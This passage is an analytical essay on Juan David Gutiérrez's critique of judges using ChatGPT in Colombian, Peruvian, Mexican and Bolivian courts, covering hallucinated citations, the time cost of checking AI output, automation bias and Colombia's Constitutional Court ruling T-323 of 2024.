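# Juan David Gutiérrez on Large Language Models in Judicial Decision-Making

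## Gutiérrez's work and the court cases behind it

Juan David Gutiérrez is a Colombian public policy scholar who studies how public bodies, particularly courts, use artificial intelligence. He holds a doctorate in public policy from Oxford University and is an associate professor at the School of Government of the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá. He began writing about chatbots in courts in early 2023, while teaching at Colombia's Universidad del Rosario. Much of this work starts from rulings and hearings in which Latin American judges consulted ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022.

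His main writings on the subject, in order:

- In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, he published a chapter on the ethical challenges of AI in judicial proceedings, in a volume of the Colombian congress of procedural law.
- In February 2023 came Verfassungsblog's *ChatGPT in Colombian Courts* (2023), an article on two Colombian cases for a blog about constitutional law.
- Two months later Gutiérrez (2023), in *Judges and Magistrates in Peru and Mexico Have ChatGPT Fever*, added a case from each of those countries. The online magazine Tech Policy Press published it.
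- In June 2024 he contributed chapter 24, "Critical appraisal of large language models in judicial decision-making" (pages 323–338), to Paul, Carmel and Cobbe's *Handbook on Public Policy and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the academic publisher Edward Elgar.
- Also in 2024 he wrote two documents for UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture. One reports a survey of judges, prosecutors and lawyers. The other is the first draft of guidelines on AI in courts, a later version of which UNESCO (2024) opened to public comment that August.
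- In June 2025 Gutiérrez and Peralta (2025), in *Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary*, reported three surveys of Colombian judges and their staff. The same month Gutiérrez and Peralta, in *Usos, percepciones y gobernanza de los sistemas de inteligencia artificial*, covered the surveys in Spanish, adding the questions about risks and rules that the English paper leaves out.

He also took part in the events he writes about. He drafted the UNESCO guidelines and gave an opinion in the proceedings that led to *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), in which Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the earliest of the rulings described below.

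### Some terms

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), which its developers train on large amounts of text. Given a question or instruction, called a prompt, the model builds its answer piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of everything written so far. In its draft guidelines, UNESCO adopted a well-known description of this process, in which the model combines words by probability "without any reference to meaning". People disagree about how well that description fits the models of 2026. For the cases of early 2023, it matters more that ChatGPT did not then look anything up in a register of statutes or a database of rulings, so it could write about Colombian health law without consulting it.

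A tutela is a Colombian court action that lets anyone ask a judge to quickly protect a fundamental right against a public authority or a private party. It is informal and widely used, and judges decide thousands of tutelas about health care every year. The losing side can appeal, and afterwards the file goes to the Constitutional Court, which picks a few cases for review.

The statement of reasons is the part of a ruling in which the judge justifies the decision. Latin American lawyers call it the "motivation", so when Gutiérrez writes of judges who used ChatGPT "to motivate" a ruling, he means that they used it to supply reasons. The losing party learns from the statement of reasons what it can contest.

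### Four cases from early 2023

Judge Juan Manuel Padilla, of a labour court in Cartagena, Colombia, heard an ordinary case about the cost of therapy for a boy with autism. The boy's mother, whom the state's welfare register classed as extremely poor, had asked his health insurer to waive the co-payments and user fees and pay for his transport to the sessions. The insurer refused the waiver, arguing that autism is not, strictly speaking, a mental disability, and she brought a tutela. In December 2022 a municipal judge ordered both the waiver and the transport, and the insurer appealed.

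Padilla upheld that decision on 30 January 2023. (Gutiérrez gives 31 January, the day the court published the ruling; the Constitutional Court dates it to the 30th.) He first gave his own reasons: the insurer had not shown that the mother could pay, the fees were a barrier to the child's treatment, and the Constitutional Court had already decided a very similar case. He then announced that he would use AI to extend the arguments for the decision he had adopted. He cited as authority Law 2213 of 2022, a statute on information technology in court proceedings that does not mention AI.

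The judge asked ChatGPT whether an autistic minor is exempt from the fees for his therapies, whether judges should grant tutelas in such cases, whether charging the fee is a barrier to health care, and whether the Constitutional Court has decided similar cases favourably. All four answers leaned towards the child. ChatGPT cited Law 1753 of 2015 as the source of the exemption, but Gutiérrez wrote on Verfassungsblog that the statute was only tangentially relevant. ChatGPT also said that the Constitutional Court had ruled favourably before, but it named no rulings. The answer about tutelas was more careful and ended with a reminder that each case depends on its facts.

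Padilla copied his questions and ChatGPT's answers into the ruling, where they fill two of the seven pages, and put the answers in quotation marks. He added that the aim was to save drafting time, not to replace the judge's decision, and that the information would first be corroborated. Nothing in the ruling shows that he or a clerk did this.

Gutiérrez calls ChatGPT's answers "determinant" to the outcome and points out that they make up about 29% of the ruling's text. *Avoiding Juris-fiction*, a World Bank blog post on AI in justice systems, repeats the figure as "almost 30%". But length is a poor guide to what a decision rests on. His better argument is that the four questions were core legal questions in the case, so Padilla had a chatbot answer what the parties had come to a judge to settle. The order of the ruling counts against this, because removing the two pages of answers leaves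 a short but complete decision, with facts, constitutional articles and a precedent. Padilla later testified that he had made up his mind before he consulted ChatGPT, and the Constitutional Court accepted that.

Eleven days after Padilla's ruling, magistrate María Victoria Quiñones of the Administrative Tribunal of Magdalena, also in northern Colombia, used ChatGPT to prepare for a virtual hearing. A contractor was suing the National Police for damages, and the parties had agreed to hold the initial hearing in the metaverse, a shared virtual space where each participant appears as an animated figure. In her order of 10 February, Quiñones asked ChatGPT what an avatar is, how to verify that an avatar is authentic, and how to verify most effectively the identity of people who connect to a virtual hearing. She transcribed the exchange and stated that the tribunal would rely on ChatGPT to understand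 the concepts and manage the hearing. The hearing took place on 15 February in Meta's Horizon Workrooms and was streamed live on YouTube.

None of Quiñones's questions to ChatGPT touched the merits of the claim. Gutiérrez concedes this but doesn't consider them merely technical, since a court must know who is behind an avatar to tell whether the parties are properly represented. That seems right, and it means the question about verification most needed a second source. In *Artificial intelligence at the bench*, an independent study of the same cases, the legal scholars Socol de la Osa and Remolina (2024) found no sign that Quiñones had checked ChatGPT's answers. They also noted that no other Colombian judge had since held a hearing in the metaverse.

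In the Peruvian case, Judge Frank Paul Flores García of a civil court in San Juan de Miraflores, in southern Lima, decided an appeal on 27 March 2023 about child support for a girl born in December 2021. He had to divide her living costs between her parents according to their means. In the eleventh recital of the ruling, he wrote that, with the assistance of ChatGPT, it was appropriate to apply "the technique of mathematical proportion". Under this method, a parent who earns twice as much as the other pays two thirds of the costs. The judge did not reproduce his prompt or ChatGPT's answer. He included a footnote with the web address of his chat, but nobody else could open it.

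So readers of the ruling can't tell whether the judge asked ChatGPT which operation to use or had it do the calculation, and Gutiérrez leaves both possibilities open. Having it do the calculation would have been worse, since ChatGPT was notorious that spring for getting calculations wrong. Gutiérrez's criticism of the footnote applies in both cases, because the judge cited a link that only he can open. This discloses that he used ChatGPT but not how he used it, and he probably misunderstood what the link does.

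Two days later, ChatGPT came up in a courtroom argument in Mexico, rather than in a ruling. The country's Electoral Tribunal was hearing an appeal about advertisements that Morena, the party of President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, had run before a campaign in the State of Mexico. The advertisements used the phrase "ya sabes quién" ("you know who"). The question was whether voters would read it as a sign of the president's support, which could have tilted the race. Reyes Rodríguez Mondragón, who presided over the tribunal's Superior Chamber, thought that the lower court had failed to analyse the phrase in context and that its judgment should therefore be overturned.

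He took out his phone to show what such an analysis might look like. He told the hearing that he had asked ChatGPT who "you know who" is, and the answer was that in Mexican politics the phrase means López Obrador, a usage that spread during the 2018 campaign. He had also asked who "the unnamable" is, and the answer was Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. He said one could also ask whether the advertisements amounted to early campaigning and get an explanation of that too. His point was that the lower court kept giving insufficient reasons even though technology had made reasons easy to find.

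Rodríguez's colleague José Luis Vargas objected immediately. He hoped this was an isolated example and not a sign of how the court would decide future cases, because he would be concerned if "our resolutions will be taken based on what ChatGPT says". He said such systems still made quite a few errors and humans would be doing this job for a good while yet. According to Socol de la Osa and Remolina, Vargas also asked what courts would be for if ChatGPT could tell everyone everything, and saw a conflict with the presumption of innocence and the rules on presenting and weighing evidence. Gutiérrez sided with Vargas because, although Rodríguez had been open about his queries, more so than the judge in Lima, he had recommended to other courts a way of finding reasons that was known to mix fact with fiction.

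### Bolivia, Brazil and beyond

By April 2023, Gutiérrez expected more such cases, and he mentioned similar reports from India and Pakistan. The idea was spreading among judges by example. In March 2023, five of the ten appeal judges seeking a seat on Chile's Supreme Court discussed AI in the judiciary, and one referred to Padilla's ruling.

The 2024 handbook chapter adds cases from Bolivia and Brazil. According to a later summary by Gutiérrez and Peralta, it covers cases in five countries where judges pasted a chatbot's answers into rulings or read them aloud in hearings without checking whether the answers were reliable.

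A Bolivian hearing had already made the news in the spring of 2023. Pagina Siete's *Without considering the Printing Law, 3 journalists are tried in criminal proceedings* (2023) reported that two members of a constitutional chamber in Santa Cruz, Jimmy López and Diego Ramírez, had set up a computer so that ChatGPT could respond during a case about three independent journalists. The Bolivian newspaper Los Tiempos reported that the presiding judge put a question to the chatbot, which answered at once, and that the judges based their decision on the exchange. They cited the constitutional promise of prompt and transparent justice and insisted, much as Padilla had, that the tool did not replace their own judgment. If that account is accurate, a chatbot's answer determined the outcome more clearly in Santa Cruz than in Cartagena, because the Santa Cruz decision apparently could not stand without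 ChatGPT's text, while Padilla's ruling can.

UNESCO lists Brazil, along with the United States and South Africa, among the countries where judges or lawyers relied on chatbots and ended up citing rulings that do not exist. Its sources include Gutiérrez's 2024 work.

Others have continued to add to the list. In 2025 Lucía Camacho, of the digital-rights organisation Derechos Digitales, counted six Latin American countries where the organisation had documented judges or prosecutors using AI, most of them in recent cases with chatbots. Her list includes Argentina and Paraguay but not Bolivia, so the true number is at least seven.

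### The oracle thesis

In the Verfassungsblog article, Gutiérrez writes that judges may use LLMs to support their work, provided they rigorously examine whatever ends up in a ruling. In the Tech Policy Press article, he allows that LLMs can help with exploring a topic, summarising a text or finding inspiration. But he criticises these judges for treating ChatGPT "as if it was an oracle". He attributes this to a lack of digital literacy, meaning knowledge of how a tool works, what it is suited to and where it fails.

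The best evidence for this is what the judges said about the tool. In a radio interview, Padilla said that ChatGPT selects the best texts on the internet and compiles them briefly and logically, and that his colleagues would be glad to save the hours they spent transcribing things already online. In the Mexican hearing, Rodríguez spoke of technology that processes databases and all the knowledge available to courts. Both men were describing a very good search engine. If ChatGPT had been one, their trust in it would have been fairly reasonable, because each answer would have been based on a document that somebody wrote. Socol de la Osa and Remolina, who are critical of all these cases, make the same mistake when they describe ChatGPT as a network with access to all information on the internet, which it did not have in early 2023.

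Some of the cases support the thesis better than others. It fits Padilla and Quiñones, who asked questions, copied down the answers and left no record of checking them, though someone may have checked. That it fits the judge in Lima is inferred from a useless footnote. It fits the answers Rodríguez read out least well, because he offered them as an illustration and most people in the courtroom will have known who "you know who" was. But it does fit his suggestion that lower courts find their reasons the same way.

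In reply, Padilla told reporters, according to Courthouse News, that by putting questions to the application "we do not stop being judges, thinking beings", and that ChatGPT did what a secretary used to do. The comparison is fair up to a point, since judges commonly sign text that somebody else drafted. But a judge can ask a secretary for the source of a proposition and expect to be shown it.

Philip Mc Grath, who wrote the World Bank post, instead praised the "courageous judges" who published their prompts along with the answers, because this let others examine the technology in real cases. He wanted more such experiments, starting with low-stakes matters such as small claims. Gutiérrez also credits the two Colombian judges with transparency, and his own method depends on it. He could analyze Padilla's ruling question by question because Padilla had printed the questions, but for the Lima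 ruling he could only point to the link.

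## Invented law and the argument from efficiency

Because Padilla had printed his four questions, Gutiérrez could put them to ChatGPT himself. He reported on Verfassungsblog that the answers differed slightly from those in the ruling. He then asked for examples of Constitutional Court rulings that supported the answers, which Padilla had not done. For one ruling, ChatGPT invented the facts and the *ratio decidendi*, the reasoning on which a decision rests. It also cited a judgment that did not exist and made up facts and a verdict for it.

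This was an informal test. Gutiérrez did not print the exchange or name the rulings, and one conversation isn't enough to estimate an error rate. The test also doesn't show that Padilla's own ruling contained invented case law, since none of the four ChatGPT answers in it named a case. But Padilla had promised to corroborate those answers, and the test gives a good idea of what he might have got if he had done so by asking ChatGPT for its sources.

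### Hallucinations and other faults

Colombia's Supreme Court has since had to define the kind of error Gutiérrez encountered. In Corte Suprema de Justicia's *AC739-2026* (2026), a decision about a lawyer's filing, Judge Martha Patricia Guzmán describes a hallucination as content that has no basis in fact but is hard to tell from a true statement. It can be a fabrication, where the source does not exist, or a distortion, where the source is real but the model misrepresents its content or scope, and Gutiérrez apparently got one of each.

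A model can also give outdated law. It learns from text collected up to a certain date, so it may accurately state a rule that the legislature has since repealed. Guzmán distinguishes this from hallucination in the strict sense, though either error can cause a litigant to lose.

An LLM's answer can also lack nuance. According to Courthouse News, ChatGPT's answer to Padilla was that "minors diagnosed with autism are exempt from paying fees for their therapies". That rule applies to every family, whereas Padilla's own reasons depended partly on whether this mother could pay.

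The same prompt can produce different wording on different runs because the model picks each piece of text partly by chance and does not always pick the most likely one. Both versions can be correct, but the variation becomes a problem when their conclusions differ. Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, an article for the Law Society of Ireland's *Gazette*, cites a study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which the same models, given the same facts and law, often reached different conclusions on hard legal questions.

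### Why checking might cancel the saving

Padilla defended his use of ChatGPT mainly on grounds of speed: it would cut drafting time and shorten the wait for a decision. Gutiérrez replied on Verfassungsblog, and two months later in Tech Policy Press, with an argument that runs as follows:

1. The output of LLMs often contains false or imprecise statements.
2. A ruling that affects fundamental rights may not rest on output that nobody has checked.
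3. So the judge must check the text in detail, sentence by sentence.
4. Checking takes significant time, which undoes any significant saving.

Gutiérrez adds that Colombian statutes let courts use information technology only where it is "suitable" for the task, and he doubts that an unreliable text generator is suitable for stating the law.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on quantities Gutiérrez does not estimate. In an example with invented numbers, a judge needs 120 minutes to write the reasons for a decision unaided. With a chatbot, she spends 10 minutes on prompts and gets a draft containing 20 statements of law or fact. She checks all 20, and each wrong one takes her another 10 minutes to replace.

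| Minutes per check | Wrong statements | Total minutes | Against 120 unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 60 | saves 60 |
| 4 | 1 | 100 | saves 20 |
| 4 | 6 | 150 | loses 30 |
| 6 | 1 | 140 | loses 20 |

With one wrong statement in the draft, she breaks even at five minutes per check. A better model only reduces the number of repairs, because she still has to check every statement to find the wrong ones. If each check takes long enough, even a nearly perfect draft saves her no time.

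### How often models are wrong in 2026

Gutiérrez wrote in 2023 that large language models' tendency to mix fact and fiction had structural causes and was unlikely to go away soon. The Corte Suprema de Justicia took the same view three years later. Guzmán reasons that no update will fix the problem, because a model predicts likely text and has no internal way to check that text against the world. She writes that when a model lacks the information it needs, it neither stops nor signals the gap, and its answers sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong.

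In his article on the Peruvian child-support ruling, Gutiérrez wrote that LLMs of this type were not trained for precise calculation. That was fair in April 2023 but is now out of date. The leading models of 2026 do research mathematics and can easily divide a child's living costs in proportion to two incomes. The judge would still have to check that the incomes in the prompt were correct.

The evidence on factual reliability is mixed. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares AI models, asks difficult questions in six fields, including law, and lets the model decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, which also include those it answered partially or not at all. In October 2026 the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini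 4 Carbon.

This rate is a share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not of all its answers. Suppose a model answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly. At a rate of 50%, it gives wrong answers to 20 of the other 40 and declines the rest. At 4%, it gives only one or two wrong answers. For a court, how often a model declines instead of answering wrongly can matter more than how much it knows. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct answers, 68%, but ranked below Gemini 4 Carbon on the net score, which also counts wrong answers against a model. A judge who plans to rely on the text has good reason to choose the model that declines more often.

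These results show that some models now signal a gap most of the time, which doesn't fit Guzmán's description of a system that never does. Progress has also been fast. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, where right and wrong answers balance. Days later Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 13, and The Decoder reported in *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* that only four of 40 models had a positive score. In October 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, even though Artificial Analysis had by then removed questions that had become too easy. Calling the problem "structural" was right in that no leading model has reached zero errors, but it was too pessimistic as a forecast that the problem would barely shrink.

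The test measures general recall, not knowledge of Colombian law, and its questions are deliberately hard, so a model's results are weak evidence of how it would handle co-payments in the Colombian health system. There is some reason to expect worse results in smaller jurisdictions, though this is an inference. Guzmán notes that models fill in plausible text where their training material is fragmentary or contradictory, and far less has been written about Colombian health law than about American federal law. Repeating Gutiérrez's test on current models, and publishing the transcripts this time, would take an afternoon and be more informative for Colombian judges than the general figures are.

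Research on legal questions has mostly covered larger jurisdictions. A 2024 study by Matthew Dahl and colleagues is still often cited for the high hallucination rates it found on American case law, but it tested models that are now several generations old. In newer work that Suttle describes, Posner and Saran found that GPT-4o, also an old model by now, applied precedent correctly and was less swayed by sympathy for the defendant than judges were.

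Suttle and the computer scientist David Lillis tested how much the quality of advocacy affects the result. They took appeals on which real judges had disagreed, from Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States, and had four LLMs of varying quality write arguments for each side. They then assigned these advocates to the sides at random and had other LLMs decide, 24,000 times in all. When the strongest advocate met the weakest, it won between 63% and over 90% of the time, depending on which model was judging. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for human judges, so this doesn't prove that LLMs do worse. But a decision can go wrong in this way without containing any false citations, so a clerk who looks up every reference will not notice the problem.

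Many legal tools now search a collection of documents before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This removes the main weakness of the ChatGPT that Padilla used, which had no case law to consult. The Corte Suprema de Justicia accepts that retrieval makes fabrication less likely, but warns that the search may miss the relevant document or find an outdated version, and that the model may paraphrase the right one inaccurately. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, add that a judge who has found a rule must still apply the version in force at the time of the events and decide whether a special statute displaces a general one. They conclude that such techniques solve narrow problems but not the larger ones, especially those that call for discretion.

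Artificial Analysis also runs a test of 120 legal tasks from the legal AI company Harvey. Under the test's current rules, work that meets every grading criterion still gets no credit if it contains one material hallucination, and an appeal court would probably be about as strict.

### Rulings and filings with invented citations

Colombian courts have begun to annul decisions for this kind of fault. The clearest example is the Corte Suprema de Justicia's *STC17832-2025* (2025), about a debt case in Sincelejo. On the morning of 11 July 2024, the creditor asked the court to seize part of the debtor's pay. That afternoon, the debtor asked it to close the case as abandoned because nothing had happened for more than two years. The dispute was over whether the creditor's request had come in time to keep the case open.

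The appeal tribunal in Sincelejo held that it had not, and quoted two Supreme Court rulings in support. Both rulings exist and deal with abandoned cases, but neither contains the passage the tribunal quoted from it. One has a similar sentence, to the effect that any kind of action can interrupt the period if it moves the case forward. The tribunal decided the appeal on a sentence it attributed to the other, that an action after the two years comes too late, but that ruling contains nothing like it. In November 2025 the Supreme Court set the decision aside and gave the tribunal 48 hours to decide again.

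The Corte Suprema de Justicia did not find that anyone in Sincelejo had used AI, and people misquoted precedents long before chatbots existed. But the Corte Suprema quoted the Corte Constitucional's warning, from the 2024 review of Padilla's ruling, that "apparent efficiency" does not excuse putting unchecked AI text into a decision. It also held that judges must take the same care whatever tools they use.

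The link to AI is more direct in a Bogotá case. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Colombia* (2026), an Oxford University survey of AI in criminal justice, the city's Superior Tribunal voided a conviction in December 2025 because the sentencing judge had relied on judgments that did not exist. The tribunal attributed them to automated or AI-assisted drafting, found that the judge had in effect delegated the decision, and referred the matter for disciplinary action.

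Lawyers make the same mistake. The filing that led to the Corte Suprema de Justicia's February 2026 decision cited six Supreme Court judgments that the court's records office could not find. When warned, the lawyer blamed a transcription error and submitted a correction with four new judgments, which he described as verifiable in the court's records. Those did not exist either. He then admitted that an AI program he used to speed up his work may have caused the errors. The court fined him fifteen monthly minimum wages.

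Suttle reports that one database held 1,598 cases of filings with hallucinated sources by July 2026. That total includes only cases somebody noticed, and it cannot be converted to an error rate without the number of filings written with AI.

These decisions support Gutiérrez's view that a ruling may not rest on unchecked text. Guzmán argues that law is special because its sources are themselves the rules. A false reference in most fields leaves the facts unchanged, but anyone who cites an invented precedent brings a rule into the case that nobody made. The Sincelejo case also involved extra work that the hypothetical example above leaves out. The tribunal had to decide the appeal again after the Supreme Court had spent time on the first attempt, and this outweighs any time that could plausibly have been saved on one draft.

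### What a check costs

The weakest step in Gutiérrez's argument is the claim that checking a model's output takes as much time as using the model saves. The Corte Suprema de Justicia, in the same decision where it calls hallucination structural, describes verification as a minimal burden because Colombia's official databases of statutes and rulings are public, free and immediately accessible. The judiciary's search tool covers the full text of decisions. Looking up the nonexistent judgment that ChatGPT gave Gutiérrez would have taken a minute or two.

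But the court was writing about whether a citation is authentic and accurate, which takes the least work to check. In Sincelejo, looking up the case numbers would have revealed nothing wrong, so somebody had to open the rulings and search for the quoted words. To find out whether a genuine passage supports the point, the judge has to read the text around it, since an omitted exception can reverse its meaning. Checking the sentences in a draft also won't reveal a contrary ruling that the draft leaves out. To find one, the judge has to repeat the research, and then Gutiérrez is right that little time is saved.

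However, judges would have to do some of this work without AI, because they should also check a clerk's draft before signing it. The fair comparison is therefore with the checking that a human draft needs. This comparison favours the chatbot in routine cases, where the judge knows the law well and will spot a wrong statement immediately. Linna and Linna note that double-checking may cancel out the time saved, and they also recommend starting with simple cases. They cite a system for answering complaints in high-volume litigation that cut a lawyer's time from 16 hours to a few minutes. Padilla's appeal was arguably a routine case, since a Constitutional Court precedent was very close to its facts, though he also had little need of ChatGPT to decide it.

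There is little evidence from courts about efficiency. The World Bank post that praised the first judges to experiment acknowledged that hard data were only starting to appear. The Blavatnik School of Government reports that judges in Colombia who use ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot say they resolve more cases in less time. One of the 20 judges in a 2025 Copilot trial said she had increased her output to 20 rulings a week. Her figure doesn't show how long she spent checking the rulings or how many a higher court later overturned.

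## Over-reliance, opacity, bias and due process

Checking protects the parties only if judges do it, and Gutiérrez doubts that they will. He worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it enough. He also objects to opacity, which makes it hard to find out how a developer built a system or why it gave a particular answer, and to biased outputs, which regularly favour some people or ideas over others.

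A court can face any of these problems without the others. A judge can rely too much on a transparent tool. For example, if a drafting tool links every statement to its source, she may stop opening the links after fifty good drafts and sign one that relies on a repealed statute. A tool that estimates damages might always produce a fair figure, but if no one can find out how, the losing party has no reasoning to contest. A tool that rates witnesses might score cleaners as less credible than managers. Publishing all its code and data would not change the scores, and a judge who reviews each case carefully may still miss a pattern that appears only across hundreds of cases.

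### Automation bias

Gutiérrez briefly raises over-reliance at the end of his Verfassungsblog discussion of the two Colombian cases. He takes the point from Lorena Flórez, a professor who had written about the same cases. She argues that judges who are overconfident in a system's impartiality or certainty may become less able to make exact judgments themselves. He cites no measurement of how often this happens.

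Padilla's case offers some support. He testified under oath that he had verified ChatGPT's answers and that they matched the Constitutional Court's case law. The Court later found that ChatGPT had named the wrong statute as the source of the exemption. Law 1753 of 2015, which it cited, is a national development plan, and the rules on fees are in an agreement of 2004, a ministry circular of 2014 and a resolution of 2016. If Padilla did check, he missed this. He also said that the text agreed with what he recognised "intuitively" as the direction of the case law, and people easily overlook a wrong detail in an answer they already agree with.

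One wrong statute in one ruling doesn't establish a tendency, though. To measure automation bias, researchers would have to plant errors in drafts and see how many the judges fail to correct, because how often judges accept correct drafts doesn't measure over-reliance. If, to use invented numbers, judges working alone misstated a rule in 10% of test cases, and judges given a draft containing that misstatement left it in 45% of the time, the draft would account for the extra 35 percentage points.

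Surveys show that judges worry about over-reliance on AI, but they don't show how judges behave. An association of judges and prosecutors in Antioquia, Colombia, told the Corte Constitucional that 31 of the 70 people it had asked thought AI tools affect a judge's independence. Only eight members had used such tools. In Shenzhen, China, the courts have an LLM that covers 85 steps of the judicial process and handles almost all civil and commercial cases. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) lists over-reliance and unclear responsibility as the main concerns there.

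### Opacity and bias

In a joint answer to the Corte Constitucional in January 2024, Gutiérrez and Flórez wrote that OpenAI was opaque about its training data, so a court could not tell whether the data were current or relevant to Colombia. They added that unbalanced data could make a system discriminate by gender, race, belief or ethnicity. They also warned that litigants who learn how a model interprets certain words could write their filings to suit it. Suttle and Lillis's experiment, in which the stronger advocate usually won before an LLM judge, makes this more plausible.

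The Court shared the concern about opacity and told judges to avoid "black box" algorithms, whose inputs and outputs are known but whose inner workings are not. Taken literally, this excludes every leading LLM of 2026, including the many that print their reasoning before they answer, because the printed steps are not a fully reliable record of how the model reached its answer. Yet the same ruling allows judges to use AI to summarise texts, and an LLM is the obvious tool for that.

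A more workable reading is that the judge must be able to check the output, even if nobody can explain how the model produced it. Nobody can trace a human judge's thoughts either, and the law relies instead on reasons that the parties can contest. On this reading, opacity does little harm when a model names a statute that anyone can look up, but a lot when it assesses a witness, because there is nothing to look up.

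Explanations may not help much with over-reliance. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study conducted with the Los Angeles Superior Court, cites earlier research which found that explanations rarely enable a person with AI advice to do better than either the person or the AI alone.

Two Colombian digital-rights groups, Fundación Karisma and El Veinte, told the Corte Constitucional that ChatGPT might favour American or European case law because its training data contain more of it. A user could not detect this, since the model's sources are untraceable. The Court concluded that both the judge and the tool should have to be impartial. A party can ask a judge with a conflict of interest to step aside, but can do little about a bias nobody has noticed. The Court's main example was HART, a system that police in Durham, England, used to predict reoffending from data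 such as gender and postcode. HART scores people and does not write text, so it is weak evidence about chatbots.

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested several LLMs for the halo effect, here the extra credit people give to someone with prestige, and for the "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to see someone as more moral because they have been wronged. Compared with human benchmarks, the models showed less of the halo effect and more of the virtuous victim effect. A court that replaced unaided judges with these models would therefore reduce the first bias but increase the second.

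Human judges set a low standard in some respects. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on human and automated judgment, lists studies that found anchoring (being pulled towards a number one has just heard), hindsight bias, and bias against out-groups. In asylum cases, outcomes varied extremely from judge to judge even though courts had assigned the cases at random. So Gutiérrez and Flórez would need to show not only that LLMs are biased, but also that judges with LLMs are more biased than judges without them, or that the bias is harder to correct. The second argument seems more promising to me, because an appeal court may repeat the trial court's mistake if both use the same model.

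### The due-process argument

Gutiérrez doesn't list the premises of his due-process argument, but they can be pieced together from the Verfassungsblog article. The first is that the parties are owed a decision reasoned by a judge. Colombian law clearly supports this. The Corte Constitucional calls the statement of reasons both a duty of judges and a fundamental right of citizens. It recognises four defects: no reasons, contradictory reasons, incomplete reasons, and reasons that are false or only apparent. The Court held that if a judge overlooks a hallucination, the reasons can be false and the ruling can violate due process.

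The other premises are Gutiérrez's objections to Padilla's ruling. He argues that the prompts asked ChatGPT the core legal questions, that the answers (about 29% of the text) were a key component of the decision, and that nothing shows anyone checked them. If all this is right, the family and the insurer received a decision in which the judge had done only part of the reasoning. The Court agreed that the questions were aimed at a possible resolution of the case.

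The wrong statute shows that any check was incomplete, so the argument depends mostly on how much the answers contributed to the decision, and the Court disagreed on that point.

Gutiérrez extends the argument to Quiñones's questions about identifying people in a virtual hearing. If an impostor uses a party's avatar, the real party loses the chance to be heard, however well the judge later reasons about the merits.

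### Ruling T-323 of 2024

A selection chamber of the Constitutional Court declined Padilla's case in April 2023, and the Court took it up only after two of its magistrates and the national ombudsman's office insisted. It then examined the due-process question on its own initiative.

In August 2023 the Court asked Padilla to testify. It also asked public bodies and judges' associations whether they had any rules on generative AI, asked legal experts what it would mean to use such tools to justify rulings, and asked engineering faculties about the tools' technical limits. The Superior Council of the Judiciary, which governs and administers Colombia's courts, replied that month that it knew of no court using such tools, although Padilla's ruling had been international news for half a year. In December the Court sent a second round of questions about possible uses, risks and remedies, and what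 the judicial branch would need to adopt the technology.

In the first round, Gutiérrez's university sent an answer that he and Flórez apparently wrote. It advised judges not to draft decisions with ChatGPT, Bard, Bing, Llama or Claude, but it opposed a ban and recommended guidelines. The joint answer of January 2024 repeated the advice against freely available chatbots and warned that the harms could far exceed the benefits, particularly with tools not built for courts. The two also told the Court that such models cannot reason, which is hard to maintain now that the leading models do research mathematics. The Corte Constitucional adopted some of their material, including a list of causes of bad output, which it repeated almost word for word.

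The Court also ran its own test on 8 March 2024, when three staff members put Padilla's questions to ChatGPT 3.5, the version he had used. One typed the questions as printed, one first said she was a Colombian labour judge, and one said she was a Colombian law student. When the first asked whether an autistic minor is exempt from the fees, the answer was that this varies by country. The "judge" got the answer that the exemption may depend on the type of disability and the family's finances. Neither answer mentioned Law 1753. The Court concluded that answers change over time and with the context a user supplies, so a judge who prints only the questions and answers has disclosed only part of what happened.

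The Court was less careful with another part of the test, in which its staff asked ChatGPT whether it could issue a judicial decision. ChatGPT answered that it could not, and the Court took this as a sign that the tool knows its own limitations. But a chatbot's claims about itself need checking as much as its claims about a statute.

On 2 August 2024 the Court held that Padilla had not violated due process. Colombian law guarantees a "natural judge", meaning one designated by law in advance, and the Court held that this judge must be human. ChatGPT had not replaced Padilla, because he had identified the applicable rules, found a precedent and resolved the case before he used the tool. The ruling was therefore valid. But the Court called his use of ChatGPT improper because he had not fully met the requirements of transparency and responsibility. He had met the privacy requirement, since he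 entered no personal data.

The ruling distinguishes between uses roughly as follows:

| Use of AI | The Court's position |
|---|---|
| Scheduling, assigning cases, digitising files, searching case law | Allowed |
| Correcting or summarising texts | Allowed if court staff review the result |
| Asking a general chatbot what autism is, or which sources to consult | Risky; the judge must meet the duties below |
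| Asking a general chatbot how to resolve a case | Not admissible |
| Letting AI interpret facts, weigh evidence, or reason or make the decision in the judge's place | Violates due process |

Transparency requires judges to tell the parties that they used AI, why they needed it, how the tool works and where its output appears in the decision. Responsibility requires judges to be trained, to verify the information and to account for its origin. Privacy requires them to protect personal data. The Court listed nine more principles, including human control, risk prevention, equality and a ban on substituting AI for human reasoning.

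The Court ordered the Superior Council (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura) to issue guidelines within four months, circulate the ruling and continue training judges. The Council sent the ruling to judicial staff across the country that September in *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024). According to the Court's press release, *La inteligencia artificial (IA) no puede sustituir al juez* (2024), the decision's effects extend beyond the parties because there were no official rules yet.

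Gutiérrez's reaction in UNESCO's *AI in the Courtroom* (2024) focused on the warnings. He stressed that text copied without review can be false and that "a judge must make value judgments", which a machine cannot do.

### Were the answers determinant?

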